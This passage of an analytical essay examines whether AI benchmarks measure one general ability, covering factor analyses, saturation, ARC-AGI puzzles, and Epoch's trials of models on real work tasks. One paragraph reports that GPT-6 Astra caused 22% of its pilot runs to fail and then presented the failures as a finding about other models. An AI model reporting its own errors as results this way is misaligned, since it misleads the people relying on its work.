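Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. Before collecting the data, Zhu had decided to use parallel analysis, which keeps only factors whose eigenvalues exceed thresholds based on random data. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, far above its threshold of 1.79, and the second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. The analysis therefore kept one factor, and the economic benchmarks did not form a separate one.

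In a one-factor analysis, the single factor accounts for all of the common variance, which is the variation that the benchmarks share with one another. To measure how dominant the first factor was, Zhu therefore extracted three factors, more than the rule allowed. The first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance.

In a three-factor version that adjusted for release date, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same factor. Zhu treats this pattern as exploratory. There is also a good reason not to read the factor as a separate ability for economic work: a general-knowledge test that penalizes made-up answers loaded on it at 0.69, higher than either of the customer-service tests.

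Keeping only one factor is weaker evidence of a single ability than it sounds. Suppose, in another invented case, that twelve benchmarks form two groups of six, each measuring its own ability. Benchmarks correlate at 0.84 within a group and 0.72 across groups, so the two abilities themselves correlate at about 0.86. The first two eigenvalues are:

*first = 1 + 5 × 0.84 + 6 × 0.72 = 9.52*

*second = 1 + 5 × 0.84 − 6 × 0.72 = 0.88*

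These figures are very close to Zhu's real ones. Parallel analysis would keep one factor, although the example was built with two abilities. Zhu attributes not finding a second factor partly to the small sample, but testing more models would not help in this example, because random data for twelve benchmarks produce a second eigenvalue slightly above 1 however large the sample is. Parallel analysis can therefore show that a second ability is not prominent, but it can't rule one out.

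### Predicting a score from the other benchmarks

In the other test, Zhu hid the scores on one economic benchmark and predicted them from the remaining eleven. One prediction used each model's average score, as a leaderboard with a single index would, and the other used three factors from the same benchmarks. If the benchmarks all measured one thing, the three factors would predict no better than the average.

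Zhu rescaled the scores so that a squared error of 1 means the prediction explains none of the variation. On the economic benchmarks, the error was about 0.23 when predicting from the average and about 0.19 when predicting from the factors, a reduction of 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). Three of the four benchmarks showed a clear improvement. For τ²-Bench, one of the customer-service tests, the interval included zero.

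Those figures come from ridge regression, which predicts a score as a weighted sum of its inputs. The result reversed with two methods based on decision trees, which sort models into groups by cut-off values. Using factors instead of the average increased the squared error by 0.23 with one method and 0.18 with the other. The ridge result is more credible, because the tree methods predicted less accurately than ridge when they used the average, and 96 models is a small sample for methods that repeatedly divide their data. But the favourable result still depends on the choice of prediction method, which Zhu's plan did not specify.

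The factors improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks even more, by 0.048 on average. A single average therefore loses some information about models, but the loss is not specific to economic work.

The forecast also doesn't show that economic benchmarks add something the others lack. If other tests predict a benchmark well, there is less reason to run it. The three factors explained 88% of the variation in GDPval scores. By Cronbach and Meehl's standard for replacing one test with another, the other benchmarks could replace GDPval if the remaining 12% were only chance error. GDPval would be worth keeping if that 12% reflected consistent differences in how well models do professional work. Finding out which is true would require running GDPval repeatedly on the same models to see whether the differences persist.

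The eleven predictors of each economic benchmark included the other three economic benchmarks, which also made the forecast easier. Zhu points out that hiding all four at once would be a stricter test. A forecast that is good overall can also be far off for one model. For example, a version of Grok 4.3 with reasoning turned off scored 1.14 standard deviations higher on GDPval than its other scores predicted.

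### Why studies find different numbers of factors

Other researchers have used different models and tests. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, did a factor analysis of ten standard benchmarks, also from Artificial Analysis. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, followed a small set of well-known benchmarks over several years of model releases.

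Two larger studies used the Open LLM Leaderboard, which publicly ranked openly available models until it closed in 2025. Ryan Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* analysed the 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of short tasks such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used models' answers to individual questions from six benchmarks.

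| Study | Models | Tests | Factors kept | Share of the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 | 12 benchmarks | 1 | 74.5% of common variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 1 | 75% of total variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 1 | 90% of total variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 parts of one benchmark | 5 | 72% of common variance |
| Hardy and colleagues | More than 4,000 | Questions from 6 benchmarks | 1 general and 6 specific | No comparable figure |

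The size of the sample explains part of the difference. With thousands of models, chance correlations between tests are tiny, so the eigenvalues from random data are all close to 1 and even a weak factor can exceed them. Kearns used parallel analysis, as Zhu did, and found five factors. In the version of the analysis that Kearns prefers, two of the five account for very little of the variance, so the count doesn't mean there are five abilities of similar importance.

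Those thousands of models are not independent, either. Hardy and colleagues note that many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are modified copies of a few base models. If one family of models is good at sarcasm and bad at shuffled objects, and people upload 300 variants of it, the data count that one pattern 300 times. When Zhu reduced this problem by repeating the analysis with one configuration per model, the first factor's share rose to 90.2%.

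The number of factors found in the same data can depend on the rule for keeping them. On Zhu's 96 configurations, parallel analysis kept one factor, but another common criterion, which weighs a model's fit against its complexity, selected four. Zhu also describes an earlier study that found eight factors in 44 benchmarks using the Kaiser criterion and a target for total variance. Unlike parallel analysis, neither rule compares the results with random data, so both tend to keep more factors.

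Hardy and colleagues instead wrote down six possible factor structures and tested how well each accounted for models' answers. In the structure they prefer, every question reflects a general factor and a second factor specific to its benchmark. This structure scored 0.95 at predicting answers that the analysis had not used, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A single general factor scored 0.90, so adding the benchmark-specific factors improves prediction slightly.

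It is also unclear what the specific factors measure. When Hardy and colleagues shuffled the questions among the benchmarks at random, the more flexible structures still fitted well. If each benchmark measured a distinct ability, they should have fitted poorly after the shuffle. Some of the specific factors may instead reflect shared wording, answer formats or near-duplicate questions.

The scale used for the scores can also change the result. When Kearns transformed the scores to stretch differences near the floor and ceiling, the first factor's share fell from 72% to 41%. The transformation probably caused the fall, because the share was 41% with or without model size in the analysis. Kearns, however, attributes the dominant factor largely to model size and presents an analysis that includes size as the remedy. When Zhu applied a similar transformation to the accuracy scores, the first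 factor's share rose to 91.8%. An argument about AGI should not depend on whether this figure is 70% or 90%.

A large general factor also isn't necessarily general intelligence, in machines or in people. Krakauer describes an earlier study of 591 models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, which also found a strong first factor. They interpreted it as achievement, similar to crystallized intelligence, and found little evidence of fluid intelligence. That interpretation fits the tests in these studies, many of which draw on school and university subjects. Under it, ARC's defenders could accept every result in the table and still say that nobody had measured what they care about.

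### Release date and model size

Newer models tend to be better than older ones at almost everything, and this alone can make scores on two tests correlate. If developers improved their models' geometry and legal writing every year through separate training, scores on both would rise together across models from several years, even though neither ability contributed to the other.

Researchers can remove the shared trend with a partial correlation, which estimates how two tests correlate among models of the same age:

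*partial r = (r − a × b) / √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²))*

The partial correlation between two tests, controlling for release date, is (r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)), where r is the correlation between the tests and a and b are each test's correlation with release date. If two tests correlate at 0.80 with each other and at 0.70 with release date, the partial correlation is (0.80 − 0.49) / 0.51, or 0.61. If each correlates at 0.85 with release date, it falls to 0.28.

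In Krakauer's data, release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. Removing the release-date trend lowered the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71, though all ten correlations stayed positive, and reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. Zhu's first factor also followed release date closely, and its share fell from 74.5% to 59.6% after adjustment for date. The size of that drop is very uncertain, since its interval runs from a 33-point fall to a 5-point rise. With one configuration per model, the drop was 24 points.

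Researchers can also adjust for the size of older, openly available models, because their developers published it. Kearns found that adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Hardy and colleagues found that the general factor rose steadily with size, while the parts specific to two reasoning benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA, hardly changed. Developers of the leading commercial models mostly keep their sizes secret, so Zhu had to rely on release dates.

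Some of the agreement between tests therefore comes from general progress, but a good deal remains after adjusting for release date. Whether to adjust depends on the purpose of the comparison. The adjusted correlations are more relevant to a firm choosing between two models released this month, because knowing that both are better than last year's doesn't help it choose. For a historian of AI, adjusting would remove much of the progress she wants to study.

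Training choices can also make scores on different tests diverge. Hardy and colleagues found that models set up to follow chat instructions did much better on the part of the score specific to an instruction-following test, but tended to do worse on the part specific to MuSR, a test of informal reasoning. The loss on MuSR was less consistent than the gain, and it could reflect the kind of models that people choose to tune this way. The correlations in these studies come from models trained with existing methods, and another method could change them.

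### What saturation does to a correlation

A correlation between tests depends on differences in models' scores. When the best models all score near 100% on a test, their scores differ little, and much of the difference is due to chance. Among the ten entries tied at the top of ARC-AGI-1, the correlation between that test and any other is undefined, because the formula divides by the spread of scores, which is zero.

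A test's reliability can fall sharply as models' true scores get closer together, even before the scores become identical. Suppose a puzzle test's true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across a wide range of models, and chance error has a standard deviation of 2 points. The test's reliability is 400 / (400 + 4), or 0.99. Among the best few models, the true scores might have a standard deviation of only 1 point, which lowers the reliability to 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.20.

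Suppose that puzzle ability and professional ability correlate at 0.90 in both groups, and that a test of professional work has a reliability of 0.90. The observed correlation would be 0.90 × √(0.99 × 0.90), or 0.85, across the wide range of models, but 0.90 × √(0.20 × 0.90), or 0.38, among the best few. The abilities are equally related in both groups, but a researcher who looked only at leading models might conclude that they were now only weakly related.

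Tests that are too hard cause the same problem. Most models score close to zero on CritPt, a physics benchmark in Zhu's set. ARC-AGI-3 went from too hard to too easy in about six months, which left researchers little time to study how leading models' scores on it correlate with their scores on other tests.

Saturation may also partly explain why Krakauer found that scores moved together less in newer models. Among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation in five benchmarks. Among seven released in the following six months, it accounted for 77%. For models released after that, it accounted for 64% of the variation in four benchmarks. Krakauer calls this the "fall" of general intelligence in AI and attributes it to companies beginning to specialize in tools, coding and long chains of reasoning.

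Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the first two periods, so the later models had less room to differ. Seven models is also a very small sample, and the last figure is based on only four. Parallel analysis did not support a second component in any group large enough to test. Specialization may well have occurred, but these data can't distinguish it from scores bunching near the maximum.

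Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores and found that the remainders tended to correlate negatively, averaging −0.24. The paper interprets this as trade-offs that general ability had hidden, in which models gain on one kind of task at the expense of another, but the subtraction itself is a simpler explanation for the average. The five benchmarks contributed almost equally to the first component, so subtracting it leaves each model with five numbers that add up to roughly zero. A model that is above zero on one benchmark therefore has to be below it on others. If the sums were exactly zero and the remainders had equal spread on every benchmark, the average correlation would be −0.25, whatever the models were like.

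Scores on MATH and GPQA, which contain hard mathematics and science problems, stayed positively correlated with each other after the subtraction. Scores on a test of school arithmetic and a test of short programs also stayed positively correlated with each other. These pairs may reflect real groups of abilities, but the subtraction makes the opposition between the groups look stronger than it is.

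### The missing abstraction tests

None of the five factor analyses includes ARC-AGI or matrix puzzles. Zhu's twelve benchmarks, the ten used by Haznitrama and colleagues, and the tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard include no abstraction test. Krakauer's wider data set has a column labelled "ARC", but it appears alongside two older tests of common sense, so it is almost certainly the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of school science questions, rather than ARC-AGI.

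The general factor in these studies is therefore poor evidence that ARC puzzles are redundant. Scores on tests of coding, science and customer service correlate closely, so it is reasonable to guess that puzzle scores would correlate with them too. But people who consider ARC special think so because it avoids the knowledge those tests have in common, so they have no reason to accept that guess. The studies don't support the claim that both kinds of test are needed either, since no factor analysis here shows puzzle scores varying separately from the others.

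The closest evidence comes from a separate part of Haznitrama and colleagues' study, which gave ten models a picture test like Raven's matrices, with eight possible answers to each question. Among the six models that also had ARC-AGI-2 scores, the two tests correlated at 0.87. The matrix scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks. Taken at face value, this is the "both needed" pattern, because the matrix scores track another puzzle test but not the benchmark average.

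The evidence is too thin to support that. In the published scores, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2, and none of the other five models reached 10%. Leaving it out lowers the correlation with the matrix test to about 0.65, and five models are too few to distinguish a correlation of that size from zero. With ten models, a measured correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.57 to 0.68.

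The matrix test also measured how well models read pictures. People in an earlier study got 81% of these picture puzzles right, while GPT-5 got 28% and Grok 4 Fast did no better than guessing. Haznitrama and colleagues turned off reasoning for Grok 4 Fast and Claude Sonnet 4 on this test because long reasoning used up their output limits. Differences in image reading and reasoning settings could easily hide a relationship between puzzle-solving and general performance. The models also date from 2025, before the best systems approached 100% on ARC-AGI-2.

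Dhar and colleagues' comparison of ARC-AGI with LMArena doesn't fill the gap either, since LMArena records only users' preferences. To fill it, a study would need to score the same models on abstraction tests, open-ended tests, and tests that separate ability from format, as in the invented example. The models would need to have been released within a few months of each other, and each test would need to be run several times to measure chance error. The harness would also need to be chosen carefully, since a poor choice could create or remove a correlation.

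Grading enough open-ended work by hand for a hundred models would be expensive, and the most famous models would be among the least useful to include. Mid-range models, whose ARC-AGI-3 scores still differ, offer the best chance of seeing whether models that score higher on puzzles also do better professional work. A strong correlation among them might not hold for the leading models, which nearly all solve the puzzles but still differ in the quality of their work.

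## Systems that do well on one kind of test and poorly on the other

Scores on two kinds of test can correlate strongly across many models even if a few models do well on one and poorly on the other. Psychologists call such a case a dissociation. A single system that earned a high puzzle score but could do almost nothing else would refute the claim that puzzles alone are enough to measure general intelligence, however strong the correlation across other models.

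### When a gap counts

If a system passes one test and fails another, the two tests may still measure the same ability, because the second may be harder. Suppose both tests depend on a single ability, measured from 0 to 100, and that passing the puzzles takes a level of 50 while passing the professional work takes 70. A system at 60 would pass the puzzles and fail the work, but no system could pass the work and fail the puzzles. If one system showed the first pattern and another showed the second, a single ability could not explain both results. Neuropsychologists look for such opposite pairs among patients with brain damage and call them double dissociations.

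The gap in scores also has to come from the system and not from the test conditions. For AI models, the conditions that matter most are the harness, the input format, and how much computing the model may use on an answer. GPT-6 Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize paid $26,000 for the lower score and $19,000 for the higher one, so greater spending doesn't explain the difference. When the puzzles were given as images, o3's accuracy on ConceptARC fell by 46 points.

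Models differ enormously in the amount of reasoning they use on the same puzzle. Chollet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one), while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. The company Poetiq built a harness that has Gemini 3 Pro refine its answers over repeated rounds. This raised accuracy on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, at about 38 times the cost per puzzle.

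A gap between a system's scores on two tests is good evidence about the system only if it remains when testers change the harness, the format and the effort. The changes must also be fair, so a harness can't contain the strategy for a game.

### Small programs that solve grids

Researchers have written several programs that solve a good share of ARC's grid puzzles but can do very little else. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has seven million parameters, while OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 had 25,000 times as many. The smaller model starts with a rough answer and some numerical working notes. It revises the notes several times, uses them to improve the answer, and repeats this cycle up to 16 times.

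CompressARC is smaller still. It starts from random settings for each puzzle, uses only that puzzle as data, and searches for the shortest description that reproduces the examples, on the theory that a rule which compresses all of them is probably the intended one. This takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card.

AlexNot, by Case and Danger, evolves small programs without a neural network and favours those that describe the examples most compactly. Hand-written pattern detectors, based on the core knowledge that ARC assumes, guide the search.

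| System | Size | Training before the test | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million parameters | No general pretraining | 45% | 8% |
| CompressARC | 76,000 parameters | None | 20% | 4% |
| AlexNot | No neural network | None, but hand-written concepts | No figure | 13.3% (public puzzles) |

These cases easily meet the standard for a dissociation. None of the three programs can read a client's letter, and no change of harness, format or effort would enable them to advise the client.

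The small programs show that a moderate score on ARC-AGI-1 is poor evidence of general intelligence in a machine. When LeGris and colleagues gave people the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, one in six solved none of them, so a network that scores 45% has outscored some people who can hold a conversation, plan a trip and learn a trade. The small programs don't refute the claim that only a generally intelligent system could score close to 100%, because their own scores are only moderate.

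Case and Danger built a variant of AlexNot that rediscovers equations in physics, the life sciences and business from a few noisy measurements, so its method also works beyond coloured grids. But the designers had to adapt the program to the new problem, and Chollet would credit the designers with that flexibility.

ARC's defenders can reply that the newer versions are meant to exclude narrow solvers. The scores partly support this reply, since both neural networks did far worse on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. AlexNot did better, scoring slightly above the 12.6% that took third place in the 2025 competition, but its designers could study the public puzzles, while the competition used private ones. Case and Danger offer only design sketches for playing the games in ARC-AGI-3, and no program as small as the systems above has yet been shown to play them.

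Defenders also appeal to efficiency. In early 2026, Chollet and colleagues thought that engineering could close the remaining accuracy gap on the grids, but that closing the efficiency gap would take new science. If efficiency means cost, however, a cost limit would exclude the general-purpose models first. AlexNot costs about $0.000035 per puzzle. According to ARC Prize (2025), that year's winning entry cost $0.20 per puzzle, and Claude Opus 4.5, then the best commercial model on ARC-AGI-2 with 37.6%, cost $2.20, about 63,000 times as much as AlexNot.

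Chollet's definition of intelligence concerns knowledge and experience, not money. CompressARC needs very little knowledge or experience, so Chollet's formula would rate it as efficient within the range of puzzles it can solve. But that range is narrow, and testers have to give it tasks other than grid puzzles to find that out.

### GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026

GPT-5.6 Sol looked like the opposite case. It had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, and OpenAI said the model had independently carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Yet Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the newsletter writer Alberto asked how a model could do such work and still lose at games that people found fairly easy.

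People found the ARC-AGI-3 games harder than Alberto thought. He believed that they reliably scored above 90%, but OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that the average tester scored 48%. Sol's failures were also less basic than readers might infer from its score. ARC Prize's analysis, which Alberto quotes, found that Sol almost always worked out how a game operated but then failed to combine what it had learned into a long plan. In the game LP85, for instance, it discovered that it had to set a piece aside until it was needed. Alberto guessed that better support for memory and planning, rather than more intelligence, would raise the score to 50%.

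On the public games, OpenAI's two memory settings raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. How much of the gap that explains depends on the comparison:

| Compared with | Gap with the official harness | Closed by the two settings | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average tester (48%) | 34.7 points | 25 points (72%) | 9.7 points |
| A score of 100% | 86.7 points | 25 points (29%) | 61.7 points |

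The set-up accounted for most of the gap between Sol and an ordinary player, but not for most of the gap between Sol and a very good player. The same model later scored 85.1% with NVIDIA's harness, though some of that improvement may be due to the harness's designers.

Better models closed the rest of the gap. ARC Prize scored Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% on July 24, two weeks after GPT-5.6. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% at the start of September with the Standard harness, so OpenAI's settings can't explain that rise. The newer model must have been better at the games, at taking notes, or both.

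Sol therefore isn't the second case needed for a double dissociation. With reasonable settings, it played unfamiliar games a little worse than the average person while doing mathematics that very few people can do. That profile is uneven, but many mathematicians are also mediocre at video games. Sol would have completed the double dissociation if it had failed to infer hidden rules under every fair set-up, but it inferred them even under the unfavourable one.

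The open-ended evidence is another weakness in the case. The proof shows great ability at one kind of open-ended work, but someone else chose the problem, so it is little evidence of whether Sol would notice that a client was about to miss a deadline.

### Perfect games and imperfect work

By autumn, the leading models had nearly perfect ARC-AGI-3 scores but still fell short on real work. Epoch AI tested them on tasks from its own work. The first round, in October 2026, had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects. Each of six models got about the same context as a new employee, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

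In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders used a rubric that set out the standards they would apply to a colleague. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65%.

Hong published results for six newer models in November, again graded by hand. None met the staff standard on any task, though two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

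| Model | ARC-AGI-3 | Epoch's work tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.95% | 65% (October) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Not tested | 65% (October) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 65% (November) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 82% (November) |

A model that scores 65% may be less than 65% of the way to doing the job, because the criteria it meets may be the easy ones. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every output if an employee had submitted it. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. When Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples to follow, it put in so much information that the chart was hard to read, while an Epoch designer produced a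 simple one.

The graphic task, which the model failed, resembles an ARC puzzle in that the model sees examples and has to work out what they have in common. Hong and colleagues list picking up patterns from examples among the things models did worse at. The pattern in a grid is exact and determines the answer, whereas a house style depends on what to leave out, which no single example shows.

The two tests compare models with different groups of people, which makes the gap look wider than it is. ARC Prize uses members of the public, while Epoch uses the standards it sets for its own staff. Most people who can solve coloured grids couldn't write a publishable report on data centers either, so falling short of Epoch's staff doesn't show that a model lacks an ability most people have. Lack of expertise doesn't explain every mistake, though, since someone with no training in AI research might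 still wonder why a fifth of the runs had come back empty.

"None met the standard on any task" also partly reflects how Epoch chooses tasks. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and it now partly automates that step. If testers drop every task that models can do, models will keep failing the rest. The finding shows that many of Epoch's tasks are still beyond the models, but not what share of its work those tasks make up.

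The 17-point gap between Astra and Fable is also less certain than it looks. Suppose the November round had about 11 tasks, like October's, and the difference between the two models' scores varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points. The 95% margin of error on the average difference would be about 13 points, so the gap would probably be real. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin would be about 20 points, and the gap could be due to chance.

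### Whether other tests find the same weakness

One organization's results aren't enough to tell whether the weakness would persist with a different harness, more effort or other graders, so evidence from other tests helps. Allowing only one attempt without feedback is also harsh, since employees usually show somebody a draft.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test whose scores don't depend on a grader's taste. AI agents had to invent a training technique as effective as one from a recent paper that they had never seen. That technique teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments worth thousands of dollars in computing time, and the best agent achieved 15% of the improvement that the paper's technique gives. The comparison is hard on the agents because it uses a human idea that worked, and researchers whose ideas achieved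 15% as much may never have published them. Even so, recent leading models did poorly at original research on both this automatic measure and a hand-graded one.

The ranking of the top two models is less consistent across tests. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on 206 tasks in eleven fields where they expect AI to be most valuable, such as chip design, finance, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although they judged it bad at software engineering. Fable leads on Epoch's work and Astra on GDPx. Two open-ended tests can rank the same models differently, just as a puzzle test and an open-ended test can, so neither result shows that one model is better at open-ended work in general.

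The weakness also appears in tasks with fixed goals. Slay the Spire is a strategy game in which the player builds a deck of cards over a long series of fights, and a computer can check whether the player won. According to Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty but only 17% at the hardest, where top players win an estimated 85%. In the game's sequel, which came out this year and which models have less information about, Astra won 35% at the hardest difficulty and top players about 95%. A model can therefore be nearly perfect at ARC's short games and far behind the best people at a long one. Some of its trouble with research may also come from the length of the work rather than its open-endedness.

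These results are still strong evidence against treating a perfect ARC-AGI-3 score as sufficient. Two models with almost the same puzzle score got quite different marks on Epoch's work, and both fell short in ways their puzzle scores did not reveal. Mollick (2026) reaches a similar view in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* after using Fable 5.2 at length. Mollick defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and calls the model "almost" AGI because it still falls well behind people on parts of many tasks. The gaps are no longer simple errors or invented facts, which in Mollick's view makes them harder to describe, and it would also be harder to write an answer key for them.

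### Whether ARC scores foretold later advances

An abstraction test could be valuable even if it misses much of what matters, provided its scores rise before other abilities do. ARC Prize says that in 2024 its benchmark "pinpointed the arrival" of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Few benchmarks had stayed difficult for models as long as ARC-AGI-1 had when o3 scored 87.5% on it that December, so the jump was good reason to expect a new kind of model.

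However, ARC detected this change but did not predict it. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1, three months before it announced o3. Along with the ARC result, OpenAI reported that o3 had made large gains in mathematics and programming, so other tests had detected the change too. ARC's contribution was to show that the gains extended to puzzles that require almost no knowledge.

The claim would be stronger if the scores had also given early warning of the next big advance, coding agents. ARC-AGI-2 offers some support. The score rose from 3% for o3 in May 2025 to 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 by that December, while coding agents improved a great deal. But METR's measurements show software agents improving steadily since 2019, long before ARC-AGI-2 existed. ARC-AGI-3 would have misled a forecaster, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% on it in March 2026 despite a time horizon of about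 12 hours on software tasks.

Puzzle scores also don't reliably show which leading model is the better programmer. GPT-6 Astra scored 95% on ARC-AGI-2 and Fable 5.1 scored 90%. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported the opposite order on Epoch's software engineering index, where Fable scored 167 and Astra scored 164. Astra did set a record of 170 in mathematics.

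ARC Prize's written analysis has predicted AI performance better than its scores have. In December 2025, ARC Prize argued that AI could reliably automate a task if the model knew enough about the subject and the task provided a way to check the result. Ten months later, Epoch found almost this pattern, with models doing best on coding and data analysis and worst on work that called for judgement. But that theory does not depend on results from ARC's coloured-grid puzzles. Other forecasts in the same analysis have held up less well. ARC Prize expected ARC-AGI-3 to require new ideas, and GPT-6 nearly saturated the test within six months of its launch. OpenAI has not said what new ideas, if any, GPT-6 contained.

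With so few episodes, a good match between ARC scores and later events could easily be a coincidence. ARC scores have jumped about once a year since 2024. If important advances in AI also come about once a year, and a jump counts as a success when an advance occurs within six months before or after it, every jump will count as a success even if the two are unrelated. A fair test requires stating the prediction in advance and counting the failures too. Before ARC-AGI-4 launches, for example, ARC Prize could name the kinds of open-ended work that should improve once scores pass, say, 50%, and give a date by which they should have improved.

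## Ways to combine the evidence into one score

Someone who has tested a system on both puzzles and open-ended work, and wants to report one number, needs a rule for combining the two results. The rule determines whether a system can get a high score with only one of the abilities. Suppose system A scores 100 on puzzles and 40 on open-ended work, while system B scores 70 on both:

| Rule | System A | System B |
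|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 70 | 70 |
| Geometric mean (the square root of the product) | 63 | 70 |
| Minimum | 40 | 70 |

The plain average ties A and B because A's 30-point lead on puzzles offsets its 30-point deficit on open-ended work. Under the geometric mean, the lead compensates only partly. A would need 49 on the work to tie B, since 100 × 49 = 70 × 70. Under the minimum, the lead doesn't compensate because only the lower score counts. A system that scored 100 on puzzles and 0 on open-ended work would get 50 under the plain average and 0 under the other two rules, so only those two require both abilities.

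The average also depends on how each test is scaled. If professionals score only 80 on the work test, and the tester rescales the scores so that 80 becomes 100, A's work score rises to 50 and B's to 87.5. Their averages become 75 and 78.75, which breaks the tie even though neither system has changed. The geometric mean is safer here, because multiplying everyone's score on one test by the same number doesn't change the ranking it produces.

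The average, geometric mean and minimum can rank the same models differently. In *AA Intelligence Index*, Raschka lists four category scores for the model Mistral Large 4: 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions. The average is 26.0, the geometric mean 23.7 and the minimum 13.0. A model that scored 24.5 in every category would have a lower average than Mistral but a higher geometric mean and minimum. But the 13.0 may only mean that the science tests are very hard. Unless the tests share a scale, such as the percentage of an expert's score, the minimum tends to identify the hardest test instead of the weakest ability.

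### Three composites in use

Hendrycks and colleagues score ten abilities out of 10 points each and add the scores to get a total out of 100. Artificial Analysis, the company whose leaderboard Zhu studied, takes a weighted average of nine tests. Epoch AI fits a statistical model to 59 benchmarks.

| Composite | Abstraction test | Open-ended test | Does a high score require both? |
|---|---|---|---|
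| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | Yes, as part of one ability | Short ones only | No |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 | No | Yes | No |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 | Yes, including GDPval and the Remote Labor Index | No |

On Hendrycks's list, ARC-style puzzles fall under on-the-spot reasoning. A system with none of that ability and full marks elsewhere would score 90 out of 100. A geometric mean would reduce this to zero, but it would lower the score surprisingly little if the system had even a little of the ability. With 10 out of 100 for reasoning and 100 for everything else, the average is 91 and the geometric mean is still 79. When a composite covers many abilities, one serious gap lowers the score severely only if the composite is the minimum of the ability scores.

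According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5 of its index weights knowledge work, coding, science and general questions equally. None of the index's nine tests resembles ARC. Three of them, which carry 35% of the weight, use rubrics or comparisons to judge work that allows many acceptable answers. In one of these, AA-Briefcase, a model works through 91 tasks from simulated multi-week business projects with thousands of source files. Model judges check its output against a rubric and compare its analysis and presentation with those of other models.

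These comparisons produce an Elo rating, the system chess players use, in which a lead of 100 points conventionally means winning about 64% of the time. To combine it with percentages, Artificial Analysis converts it as follows:

*component score = (Elo − 500) / 2000, kept between 0 and 1*

An Elo rating of 1,000 becomes a score of 25%, and one of 1,100 becomes 30%. AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15%, so the extra 100 Elo points add 0.75 points to the index. If the company had divided by 1,000 instead of 2,000, the same lead would add 1.5 points. The choice of range therefore affects how much open-ended work counts, just as the official weight does.

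The index lets a high score on one test make up for a low score on another, but some of its tests are much stricter in how they score each task. In a test of office automation, a model gets no credit for a task if it breaks any of the rules it was supposed to follow. GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long professional documents, gives credit only when an answer meets every criterion, and there are about 13 per task. GPT-6 Astra scored 33.2% on it in September 2026. If a model's failures on different criteria were independent, meeting 92% of them would be enough to get that score. So a model can score low on this test even when its answers meet most of the criteria.

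### How Epoch's index fits one number

The method behind Epoch's index comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They wanted to compare models that had never taken the same tests, so they placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is:

*expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))*

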